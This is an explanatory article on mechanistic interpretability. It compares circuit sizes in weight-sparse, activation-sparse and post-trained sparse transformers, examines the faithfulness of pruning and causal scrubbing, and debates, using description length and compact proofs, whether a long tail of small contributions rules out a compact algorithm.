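In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers explains why they chose to make the weights sparse. When most weights are zero, each unit is guaranteed to interact with few others, and no stray weights connect unrelated features. Sparsity also discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons, since each extra neuron uses up some of a fixed supply of nonzero weights.

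### Sixteen times fewer edges

The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. These edges are much finer than the edges counted in GPT-2 small, which connect whole heads and layers.

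Gao and colleagues search for the smallest circuit for a task by training a mask over nodes, much as Edge Pruning trains one over edges. They use mean ablation, with averages from the training text, and minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 86% every time.

Circuits in a sparse model had, on average across the tasks, about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicts code equally well. Ablating a circuit's nodes in the otherwise intact sparse model severely damaged the model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

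The factor of 16 held at every level of task loss, so if a more accurate circuit takes five times as many edges in the dense model, it also takes about five times as many in the sparse one. Sparse training made the tail much shorter in absolute terms, but returns still diminish at about the same relative rate.

Part of the difference comes from how edges are counted. The method removes nodes, then counts the nonzero weights between those that remain, so a sparse model's circuit would have far fewer edges than a dense model's even with the same number of nodes. If ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model might have 15.

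*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) avoids this problem by counting nodes in a replication on short stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and for a simplified version of indirect object identification. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin.

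### A circuit with nine edges

The OpenAI circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The string opens with either (" or (', each a single token, and the model must close it with the matching mark. The computation has two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both opening tokens, so it detects that a string has opened. A second neuron is positive on (" and negative on (', so it records the type.
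2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last position is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening token and copies the type from there. A positive result raises the logit of the double quotation mark, and a negative one raises that of the single mark.

Suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening token and 0 at 20 others. The opening token then gets an attention weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 20), or 88%. If the type is +1 for a double quotation mark, −1 for a single one, and 0 at the other tokens, the head outputs +0.88 or −0.88.

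The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to this circuit. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, a single neuron would have 4,096 edges. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

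The researchers chose the string circuit and two others for their apparent simplicity, so its nine edges are not typical of the 20 tasks. Each of the three circuits took about a day to work out, including removing leftover nodes by hand.

Another of the three circuits has a small tail of minor parts. It determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The diagram of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it omits 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that the researchers judged redundant. The omitted attention layer mostly amplifies the bracket count from the layer before. When the researchers replaced its output on the channel carrying this count with a linear function of the earlier layer's output, the loss on ordinary code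 rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they zeroed it. Even with so few weights, training produced extra parts that strengthen a signal without adding a step to the computation.

The short description predicts how the intact sparse model fails. The first head takes an average, so a long list should dilute the signal, and the model does close long nested lists with too few brackets.

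### What pruning can hide

A small circuit may also leave out a tail that the intact network uses. Drori found that this can happen because of the division in the final normalisation step, which also causes some self-repair. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and the final vector has a size of 10. The signal after division is 2.0 / 10 = 0.2. A circuit that keeps only two of those nodes adds 0.2, but if ablation has also shrunk the vector to a size of 1, the signal after division is still 0.2, so the other 18 nodes appear to do nothing.

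When Drori held the divisors at their values from the intact model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same task loss. Gao and colleagues also rescale each circuit's final logits before measuring its loss, which could similarly compensate for missing weak contributions. The recovered share F, however, falls when a circuit's preference is correct but too weak. This difference is another reason not to compare the 9 edges for closing strings with the 1,000 that Elimadi's standard model needed for 85% on indirect object identification.

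Pruning can find circuits for tasks that the network never learned. Drori searched for a circuit that outputs "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and about 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. Choosing the right pronoun, which the network had learned to do, took about 10 nodes at a similar loss. Finding a circuit of 30 nodes therefore does not prove that the network has a mechanism for the task.

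To test whether circuits generalise like the model, Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences with one male and one female name, where the right pronoun matches the first name. In 77 runs the circuit reached the target loss. Many of these circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, as they would if they chose the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so it must have chosen the pronoun in some other way.

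Drori used zero ablation in these tests because it gave smaller circuits, while the OpenAI researchers used mean ablation. Drori suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful but would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training, but the size of sparse training's advantage will remain uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with a more faithful method.

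### The cost in capability

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Wider models improve this trade-off. When Gao and colleagues increased the width and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both the loss on code and the size of the circuits fell. They could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

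Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

The sparse model reaches the same loss with fewer nonzero weights per neuron, but it has many more neurons and channels, so models compared at equal loss differ in size. The result is consistent with superposition being a cause of the long tail of small contributions.

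### Eight active neurons per layer

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited neuron activity instead of weights. Their five-layer model was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on their output at each position. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer reaches the same loss, so the sparse model needed an MLP eight times as wide to match it.

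They trained 35 models of different widths and sparsities and fitted the loss as

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of MLP neurons divided by the 256 channels of the residual stream, and K is the number that can be active. According to this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. The formula comes from very small models, so it may not hold for large ones.

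To find circuits, the researchers ranked neurons by their effect on the model's predicted next word, then searched for groups that preserve that word's probability when all other MLP neurons are set to zero. Attention heads stay active and do not count toward circuit size. The median circuit needed 12 neurons to give the word at least 95% of its original probability, and 15 of the 16 prompts needed no more than 50. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons preserved the prediction "eat". They include neurons that detect the last few words, one that responds to hunger, and some that promote verbs.

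The researchers also removed each circuit from the intact model. These are five of the 16 prompts, identified by the predicted word:

| Word | Neurons needed for 95% | Probability left after removing them | Probability left after removing a 20-neuron circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 20% | 14% |
| table | 19 | 1% | 1% |
| read | 10 | 60% | 38% |
| mirror | 3 | 91% | 63% |
| door | 49 | 2% | 71% |

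The percentages are shares of the intact model's probability for the word. Removing 11 random neurons in the "eat" example left 99.8%, so the circuits do contain important neurons. But while three neurons are enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", removing them barely lowers its probability. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that redundant pathways support the same word.

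Probabilities near 100% make both results look closer to the intact model's than they are. The intact model gives "mirror" odds of about 1,000 to 1 over all other words combined. The three neurons alone give it 24 to 1, and the model without them gives it about 9 to 1. The circuit therefore misses much of the model's confidence despite its 96% score. Removing it does more damage than the 91% suggests, though the rest of the network still clearly predicts the word.

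Three neurons are enough to produce "mirror", but because of this redundancy, explaining why the model predicts the word would also require including the other routes. Some of those routes may appear only after the ablation, because removing neurons in one layer can change which eight are most active in the next. Recording which neurons are active before and after the ablation would distinguish these routes from the ones that were already active.

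Sparse training clearly improved the individual neurons. Given a description of what a neuron responds to, a language model could pick out its active examples with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in the dense model with the same loss. But the experiment doesn't show that sparse training shortened the circuits, because Korznikov and colleagues report no circuit sizes for that dense model. Oskin also found very small sufficient sets in a dense model, although with a more lenient test.

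### Making an existing model sparse

Training from scratch is not the only option. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from finished models and trained them further to use less attention. They added a gate to every link between a position and an earlier one within each head. With q_i as the query at position i and k_j as the key at position j, the gate is open with probability σ(q_i · k_j), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Training solves the problem

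minimise Σ σ(q_i · k_j), subject to loss ≤ τ

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and τ is the highest loss the researchers will accept. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is below τ and decreases while it is above τ.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss τ | Links still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. The increases of 0.02 and 0.04 nats mean the models give the correct next token about 2% and 4% less probability on average. The true effect of sparsity may be somewhat larger, since the original models used for comparison did not get the extra training.

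Draye and colleagues then ranked heads and links separately for each prompt and counted how many of each they had to keep to reach 90% of the logit difference. The sparse models needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer links and 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads, on tasks that included indirect object identification and choosing a later year. On a prompt that repeats a sequence of letters, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9. The reduction in heads is better evidence of a shorter tail than the reduction in links, because the training penalised open links directly and most links could no longer contribute anything.

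Deleting parts of a finished model without training it to reorganise has a very different effect. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons with the smallest weights. All 26 heads of the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification remained, but the name movers now lowered the model's preference for the right name, and accuracy fell to 17.7%. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that zeroing weights in trained vision transformers made their circuits slightly larger on average. Having few weights is apparently not enough to make circuits small; the network also has to learn to do the task with them.

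### From sparse networks back to dense ones

If a sparse network can do a task, a small mechanism for that task exists. A dense network may use a different mechanism to give the same answers.

In the post-training experiment, the sparse model's circuit differed substantially from the dense model's, even though the sparse model started from the dense model's weights. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in GPT-2 before and after sparse training and found that only 40% to 50% were the same. Within heads, the links left open in the sparse model overlapped with the strongest links in the dense one by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. They say they did not aim to preserve the original circuit and that their training creates a new organisation. Sparse training therefore changed which heads mattered most, rather than only removing the dense model's long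 tail of small contributions.

A dense network could still run a similar mechanism, spread across more neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one of their sparse layers, which had 8,192. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity in the dense layer. Each dense neuron's activity was in turn spread over about 150 sparse neurons. Compressing the layer therefore spread one neuron's function across many without adding anything to the computation. These figures measure which neurons are active together, not the effect of ablating one, so they show how a tail could arise but not how long it would be on a recovery curve.

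OpenAI's models offer some evidence that sparse and dense networks share mechanisms. Long nested lists should confuse the sparse model, given how its bracket circuit works, and they also confuse dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues tested the connection more directly by training a sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate its residual stream into that of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that predicts a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect.

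The researchers call these results preliminary, and the sparse model's training rewarded it for matching the dense one. The experiment shows that the dense model's answer depends on a direction corresponding to the type of quotation mark. It doesn't show how many components write to that direction or read from it, which determines the length of the dense model's tail.

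## Whether a long tail rules out a compact algorithm

A dense network's tail may really be as long as its recovery curve suggests, with no better ranking or choice of units left to shorten it. The argument that such a network has no compact algorithm for the task goes like this:

1. Recovering nearly all of the behaviour takes thousands of parts.
2. An accurate explanation has to mention every one of those parts.
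3. Therefore no accurate explanation is short, and the network has no compact algorithm.

The first step is open to dispute for any given curve, because a curve gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit. The second step is weaker, because it assumes that an explanation gets longer with every part it covers, when one sentence can cover a thousand parts that all do the same thing. An explanation's length should be measured by its description length, the number of bits needed to state it.

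### Two networks with the same recovery curve

Suppose two networks do the same task. In both, ten heads contribute 9% of the behaviour each, and 1,000 other components contribute about 0.01% each. If the contributions add, recovering 90% of the behaviour takes 10 components in either network, 95% takes 510 and 99% takes 910.

In the first network, all 1,000 components follow a single rule by detecting the same thing, such as the name that has occurred only once, and pushing the answer towards it with slightly different strengths. In the second network, each component has its own condition. One responds to a certain surname after a certain verb, for example, and another to a date in brackets. Each matters on only a few prompts, so its average contribution is small.

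Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe what each of the ten heads does, 200 bits to state the shared rule, 8 bits to give a component's strength (enough for 256 levels) and 50 bits to state a separate condition and its effect. The explanations then have these lengths in bits:

| | One rule, separate strengths | One rule, total strength only | Separate conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
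| Shared rule | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| The other 1,000 components | 8,000 | 8 | 50,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 1,208 | 51,000 |

The totals leave out the cost of listing which components belong to the circuit, which is the same for both networks.

The values in the middle column are possible because all 1,000 components of the first network respond to the same thing, so only the sum of their strengths affects the answer. Their individual strengths matter only for predicting what happens when researchers ablate some of the components. Explaining the last 10% of the behaviour therefore takes 208 bits in the first network and 50,000 in the second, although the two recovery curves are identical. The curves don't show this difference because F(k) is an average over prompts. Measuring each component's effect on each prompt would distinguish the networks, since the effects rise and fall together in the first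 network but not in the second.

The second network shows that the argument's conclusion can be true. Even there, whether the explanation is compact depends on how accurate it has to be. Explaining the first 90% of the behaviour takes 1,000 bits, and explaining 99% takes 46,000. The English past tense similarly has a one-line rule ("add -ed") and a long list of irregular verbs, but few people would say the list shows there is no rule.

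### Many heads, one formula

The in-context labelling circuit that Gao and Gao studied, with its roughly ninety reader heads, has something in common with the first network. Gao and Gao found that one formula describes how much attention each reader pays to the labels whose recorded class matches that of the new sentence:

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + R)

Here m is the share of the head's attention that goes to matching labels, N is the number of labels in the prompt, and n is the number that match. L is the head's preference for a matching label over a non-matching one, and R is the combined pull of everything else in the prompt. Much of R comes from the first position, an "attention sink" that absorbs heads' surplus attention. Gao and Gao started with three constants per head, but two of them appear only as a sum, so the data can determine only L and R.

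Take a head with L = 2 and R = 10, and a prompt with twelve labelled examples. With two classes, six labels match and the head gives them 73% of its attention. With six classes, only two labels match and they get 42%.

The formula follows from how attention turns scores into weights. The empirical claim is that L and R stay the same for a given head when the prompt changes. On twelve-example prompts with two to six classes, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. Gao and Gao then kept the constants fixed and predicted the attention on prompts with one example per class, which they had not used for fitting. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

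The formula was less accurate on longer prompts. Gao and Gao had set a success threshold in advance, a median error below 0.07 on eighteen-example prompts, but the errors were 0.15 and 0.13, and the formula overestimated the attention of more than 90% of heads. One Qwen head gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine, while the formula would predict about 25% for nine. Each head seems to split a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, however many there are, but Gao and Gao cannot explain why.

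At 8 bits per constant, the formula describes 140 heads with 2,240 bits. But it covers only one property of each head, the total attention the head gives to matching labels. It leaves out how the head detects a match and what the head writes to the residual stream.

The recognition step is less uniform. Two heads write a signal for the class of the new sentence, and each reader detects it along its own direction in the residual stream. About 64% of the signal lies in the space that the readers' directions span, compared with 4% for a random space of the same dimension, but the signal does not line up with any single reader's direction. The readers therefore perform the same function but implement it differently in their weights, and a full description would have to include those differences.

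The writer heads, which record the class at each label, are simpler. For a given task, they all write along the same direction at every label. Gao and Gao tested this direction on rules that the model normally fails to learn from examples, such as whether a word belongs to the odd or even group. Adding this direction to the labels by hand raised accuracy from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the circuit can use the signal even when the writer heads don't supply it.

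Gao and Gao also built a small transformer with hand-set weights that carries out the same lookup, using readers that all follow one specification. With a limit on how much each reader could write, the margin was 0.16 nats with one reader, 0.49 with three, 1.25 with eight and 2.53 with twenty. The behaviour therefore needs many weak heads, even though the network runs a compact algorithm by construction. This shows that the second step of the argument does not hold in general, though the readers in pretrained models are probably less uniform, as the experiment with three boosted readers suggested.

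### A short circuit with a long list inside

Counting parts can also make an explanation look shorter than it is. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, all of whom the model assigned to the right sport with a probability above 50%. Their simplified circuit has three steps:

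1. The first two layers gather the parts of the athlete's name at its last token.
2. The next five MLP layers turn the combined name into a representation of the athlete, which includes the sport.
3. A few attention heads, one of them especially important, copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

The researchers could greatly simplify the first and last steps. For two-token names, the sum of two table entries, one for the first name and one for the surname, was a reasonable substitute for the first step. Replacing the last step with a fixed linear map taken from the weights of the most important head lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%.

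The middle step remains a stack of five whole MLP layers. The researchers removed the text before the name and ablated the attention heads from the third layer onwards. With five MLP layers, the circuit then gave the right sport for 85% of athletes, and using more layers raised this to as much as 94%.

A diagram of this circuit has three boxes, but the middle one contains a list of facts. If the three sports are equally common and can't be predicted from an athlete's name, no rule would shorten the list, and recording the sport of 1,500 athletes takes about 2,400 bits. That is twice the length of the shortest explanation of the invented network with 1,010 components.

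### Replacing parts with stated rules

Ablation tests which parts a circuit needs, but an explanation also covers what those parts do. Causal scrubbing tests this by replacing a part's activity with its activity on a different input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, if a head is thought to register only whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, researchers can swap in its output from any other string that gives the same result. The score is the share of the loss recovered, as in the general formula for F. An incomplete description of what the parts do lowers the score even if the circuit contains all the right parts.

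Researchers applied the method to induction heads in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. According to the standard account, an earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head then attends to a token whose mark matches the current token, and copies that token. The account makes separate claims about the induction head's value, key and query inputs. These claims recovered 90%, 79% and 51% of the induction heads' effect on the loss when tested one at a time, but only 35% when tested together.

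The researchers then revised the account step by step:

| Explanation of the inputs to the induction heads | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous token | 62% |
| Also lets the match depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads unsimplified | 91% |
| Replaces three of those four, for the queries, with the rule "attend to the current token" | 86% |

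The improvement from 35% to 76% came from better rules, not from a list of minor parts. The step to 91% came from running four heads as they are instead of simplifying them. The researchers were happy with the score but not with how little the explanation specified, and putting a rule back in place of some of those heads lowered the score by five points. They did not claim that people could fully understand their explanation.

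A second study used a small transformer trained to judge whether the brackets in a string are balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many closing as opening brackets and no closing bracket comes before its partner. The researchers believed that two heads check the first condition and a third head checks the second. This explanation recovered 88%, and 93% once they added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket.

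More detailed explanations scored lower. Specifying where the first two heads get their count reduced the score to 88%. A detailed account of the third head scored 77%, or 84% after a correction to how the model calculates proportions. The complete explanation, with the details for all three heads, scored 72%. The losses from the two halves roughly added up to the total loss, and the researchers concluded that they had not explained important pieces of the behaviour.

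Even these percentages make the explanation look better than it is. Zero on the scale is a loss of 4.30, which the model gets when its answers are shuffled. That loss is very high because the model is so confident. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a classifier that ignored the string and always gave that probability would have a loss of about 0.57. That is 87% on this scale, better than the complete explanation. The researchers acknowledged that the full explanation did worse than a constant guess, but still thought it meaningful because each mistake adds a lot to a confident model's loss. With the detailed account of the first two heads, the model judged 87% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

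Both studies are evidence against expecting a simple algorithm, once found, to explain nearly everything. The bracket checker has only six heads, and a few lines of code can solve its task, yet small inaccuracies in the rules added up. The unexplained remainder here consists of details in how a few parts work rather than a long tail of components, so a recovery curve that keeps those parts whole would not show it.

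### Short proofs and small errors

A stricter test of an explanation is to use it in a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the models are right on 99.9% of inputs.

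The mechanism is simple to describe. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next lower one, so most of its attention goes to the largest, which it copies to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Testing all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long computation. A shorter proof tests fewer cases and relies on the explanation for the rest. Wherever the explanation doesn't determine what the model does, the proof has to assume the worst. These are four of their 102 strategies:

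| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check attention, copying and the direct path separately | 34 million | 95% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 70% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the matrices behind attention and the direct path | 2 million | 28% |

(The direct path is the last number's own effect on the output, which bypasses the head. The final proof makes the attention and direct-path parts cheaper for large models, but not the copying part, so its overall cost grows at the same rate as that of the third proof.)

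A partial understanding of the mechanism makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by only five percentage points. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points.

The difficulty comes from small errors with no apparent structure. In the explanation, attention depends only on the size of each number. This is very nearly true, because the pattern it describes is on average about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern in the attention matrix. But that matrix is the product of several others, each of which contains small deviations. In the real model, these deviations hardly affect the result. A proof that simplifies each matrix separately must allow for the worst way they could combine, so its error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and too loose to guarantee anything useful.

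The same problem arises when errors add up. If 1,000 components each deviate from a rule by up to 0.01, the deviations total 10 in the worst case. If they are random and independent, the total will typically be about 0.3. Ruling out the worst case requires checking the deviations or having a reason why they don't all go in the same direction. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many networks there is no short reason that a person could understand.

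This is the best evidence that a tail can be hard to explain even when the main mechanism is simple. But it concerns guarantees that hold over all inputs. One sentence is enough to describe how the model usually finds the largest number. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, which would not have to assume the worst about every small deviation.

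The researchers also could not do much to shorten the part of the proof that covers copying. The model stores 64 numbers in a space of 32 dimensions, so the codes for different numbers overlap. They attribute part of the difficulty to gaps in their understanding of how copying works, and a better explanation might still shorten that part of the proof.

### Measuring how compact an explanation is

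The dispute is hard to settle partly because "compact" has no agreed meaning. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, proposes a formal one. In this framework, an algorithm is a graph of steps, each labelled with an operation. A program implements the algorithm if it can be built by filling in each operation with a smaller program.

One program can implement several algorithms at different levels of detail. Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly taking the remainder of one number divided by the other. A program that computes each remainder by repeated subtraction implements both this algorithm and a longer one that spells out the subtractions. The shorter description is accurate even though it leaves out steps the program performs. By the same reasoning, an explanation of a network can include the step "copy the matching label" without listing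 every head that does the copying.

Seiller calls an algorithm A a succinct description of a program P if

size(A) ≤ f(size(P))

where f(n) grows more slowly than n, so that f(n)/n approaches zero for large n. The purpose is to exclude descriptions that merely restate the program. The full list of a neural network's matrices does specify a computation, but Seiller argues that it tells us too little to count as an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

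For any one network, the answer depends on f, which Seiller leaves open. For a program of size 124 million, f(n) = √n allows an algorithm of size 11,000, while f(n) = n/log₂(n) allows one of size 4.6 million. The answer also depends on which operations count as single steps. A graph with one step labelled "do the task" is as small as possible, and any program for the task implements it. The DeepMind circuit has a milder form of this problem, because it uses a single box for looking up athletes.

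Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, avoid it by also charging for what is inside each box. Their compositional description length is the sum of three costs:

total = wiring + components + interpretation

The first is the number of bits needed to specify how the components connect, and the second is the number needed to specify what each component computes. The third is the effort needed to relate those computations to concepts a person understands, so it depends on the person.

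Splitting a component into simpler ones shortens the description of the components but lengthens the description of the wiring. The athlete circuit has wiring that is very simple to describe and one component that needs a very long description. A circuit of 1,000 neurons that follow one rule has more wiring, but a single description of the rule can cover all of them. A recovery curve is a poor substitute for the total length of the two descriptions, because it measures neither the contents of the components nor any regularity in the wiring.

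In Gauderis and colleagues' approach, the researcher first decides how far the explanation may depart from the model, then looks for the shortest explanation within that limit. In the invented network with separate conditions, an explanation of 1,000 bits is enough for a limit of 10%, but a limit of 1% requires 46,000 bits. A claim that a network has a compact algorithm is therefore incomplete without a specified limit.

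The compositional description length is provably an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation. As with circuit size, finding a long description does not show that no shorter one exists. No general procedure can settle the question, because the length of the shortest program that produces a given object is not computable. A long tail and a failed search for a compact account can each make such an account seem less likely, but neither proves that none exists.

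### Why most programs have no short form

A counting argument seems to provide the missing proof. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−20) descriptions shorter than n − 20 bits. Each description specifies at most one string, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. If each program has its own string, almost all programs are nearly as short as possible.

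*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a network's internal states. A network that stores its numbers with finite precision has a finite number N of possible states. Any set of those states counts as a property, so there are 2^N properties. One can specify any property by listing the states that have it, but the list may be far too long for any practical science. Even a single residual stream vector in GPT-2 small, stored as 768 numbers of 16 bits, has 2^12,288 possible states.

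These arguments describe typical programs and typical properties, but a trained network is not a random choice from all possible networks. The models that find the largest of four numbers are far from typical. Each has 8,320 weights, which take about 266,000 bits to store at 32 bits each. With standard software, a training script of 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits, could reproduce those weights from a random seed. The script is at least sixteen times shorter than the weights it describes, and by the counting argument, weights with such a short description are extraordinarily rare.

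But that script doesn't explain how the models work. Anyone who wanted to know would have to run it and study the trained models. Gauderis and colleagues similarly argue that standard measures of complexity are a poor model of human understanding because they assume unlimited computing power. For large language models, a description of the training usually isn't even shorter than the weights, because the training text takes up more space.

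*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about trained weights by estimating the length of the shortest program that could produce them. The method rounds each weight to a fixed number of binary digits, separates the digits into layers from most to least significant, and cuts each layer into blocks of four by four digits. A table built by running many very small programs records how often they output each block, and blocks they output often count as simple.

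The estimated complexity fell as networks learned and rose when they began to overfit, memorising their training examples at the expense of new ones. It also tracked "grokking", in which a network memorises its examples first and learns the general rule much later. Across 100 pretrained image models, the reduction relative to random weights was concentrated in the most significant digits. The researchers suggest that digits showing no reduction can be safely discarded when compressing a model. If so, much of the information in the weights cannot be shortened and is not needed for the behaviour.

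Trained weights are therefore more regular than random ones, as we would expect if they implemented a compact mechanism, but this evidence is indirect. Estimated complexity can fall and still leave a long description, and blocks of sixteen digits can't reveal larger-scale regularities. The complexity of the weights also differs from the complexity of what they compute. Specifying the order of the 3,072 neurons in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers takes about 31,000 bits, but reordering them along with their weights doesn't change the layer's output.

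### Who expects a compact account

Gauderis and colleagues state the optimistic position most explicitly. They adopt a conjecture known as explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system that has learned something about the world. They reason that a model does well at a task by exploiting regularities, which are often the same ones people use to understand the task. Compressing the model while preserving its most important behaviour should then leave something people can follow. Their formal results don't depend on this conjecture, and if a network has no simpler decomposition, the search for one will fail.

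They also cite a result from approximation theory to argue that the wiring need not become unmanageable. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into simple pieces that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of pieces grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. But this limit still allows very long explanations, because a computer can also efficiently use a table of a million unrelated facts. The result also concerns only the function itself, and a trained network may calculate that function in a less tidy way.

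*Xeno-Interpretability* takes a more doubtful view. It proposes that models may use stable internal representations whose structure researchers can measure more precisely than they can express its meaning in human terms. In the terms of Gauderis and colleagues, such a representation might be easy to specify concisely as a component but hard to interpret. A short mathematical description of it would then give little understanding. The study presents this as a question to investigate, not an established fact about current models.

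For circuits with many weak parts, Gao and Gao propose reporting whether the network concentrates each step in a few heads or sums it over many. When a step is summed over many heads, they describe the direction that the group reads or writes and compare it with random directions. They regard such a group as a circuit in the ordinary sense, even though no single head is responsible for the result. This explanation is shorter than a list of heads, but it leaves out what distinguishes one head from another.

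Explanatory optimism covers only most of a network's important behaviour, while the proofs of Gross and colleagues must account for every deviation that could change an answer. A network can therefore meet the optimists' standard and still have no short proof, as is the case for the models that find the largest number. The two positions conflict only when the small contributions decide something that matters, such as a fact that the model recalls on one prompt in a thousand. In that case, a compact rule for the other 999 prompts is still correct, but it can't replace the list of small contributions.
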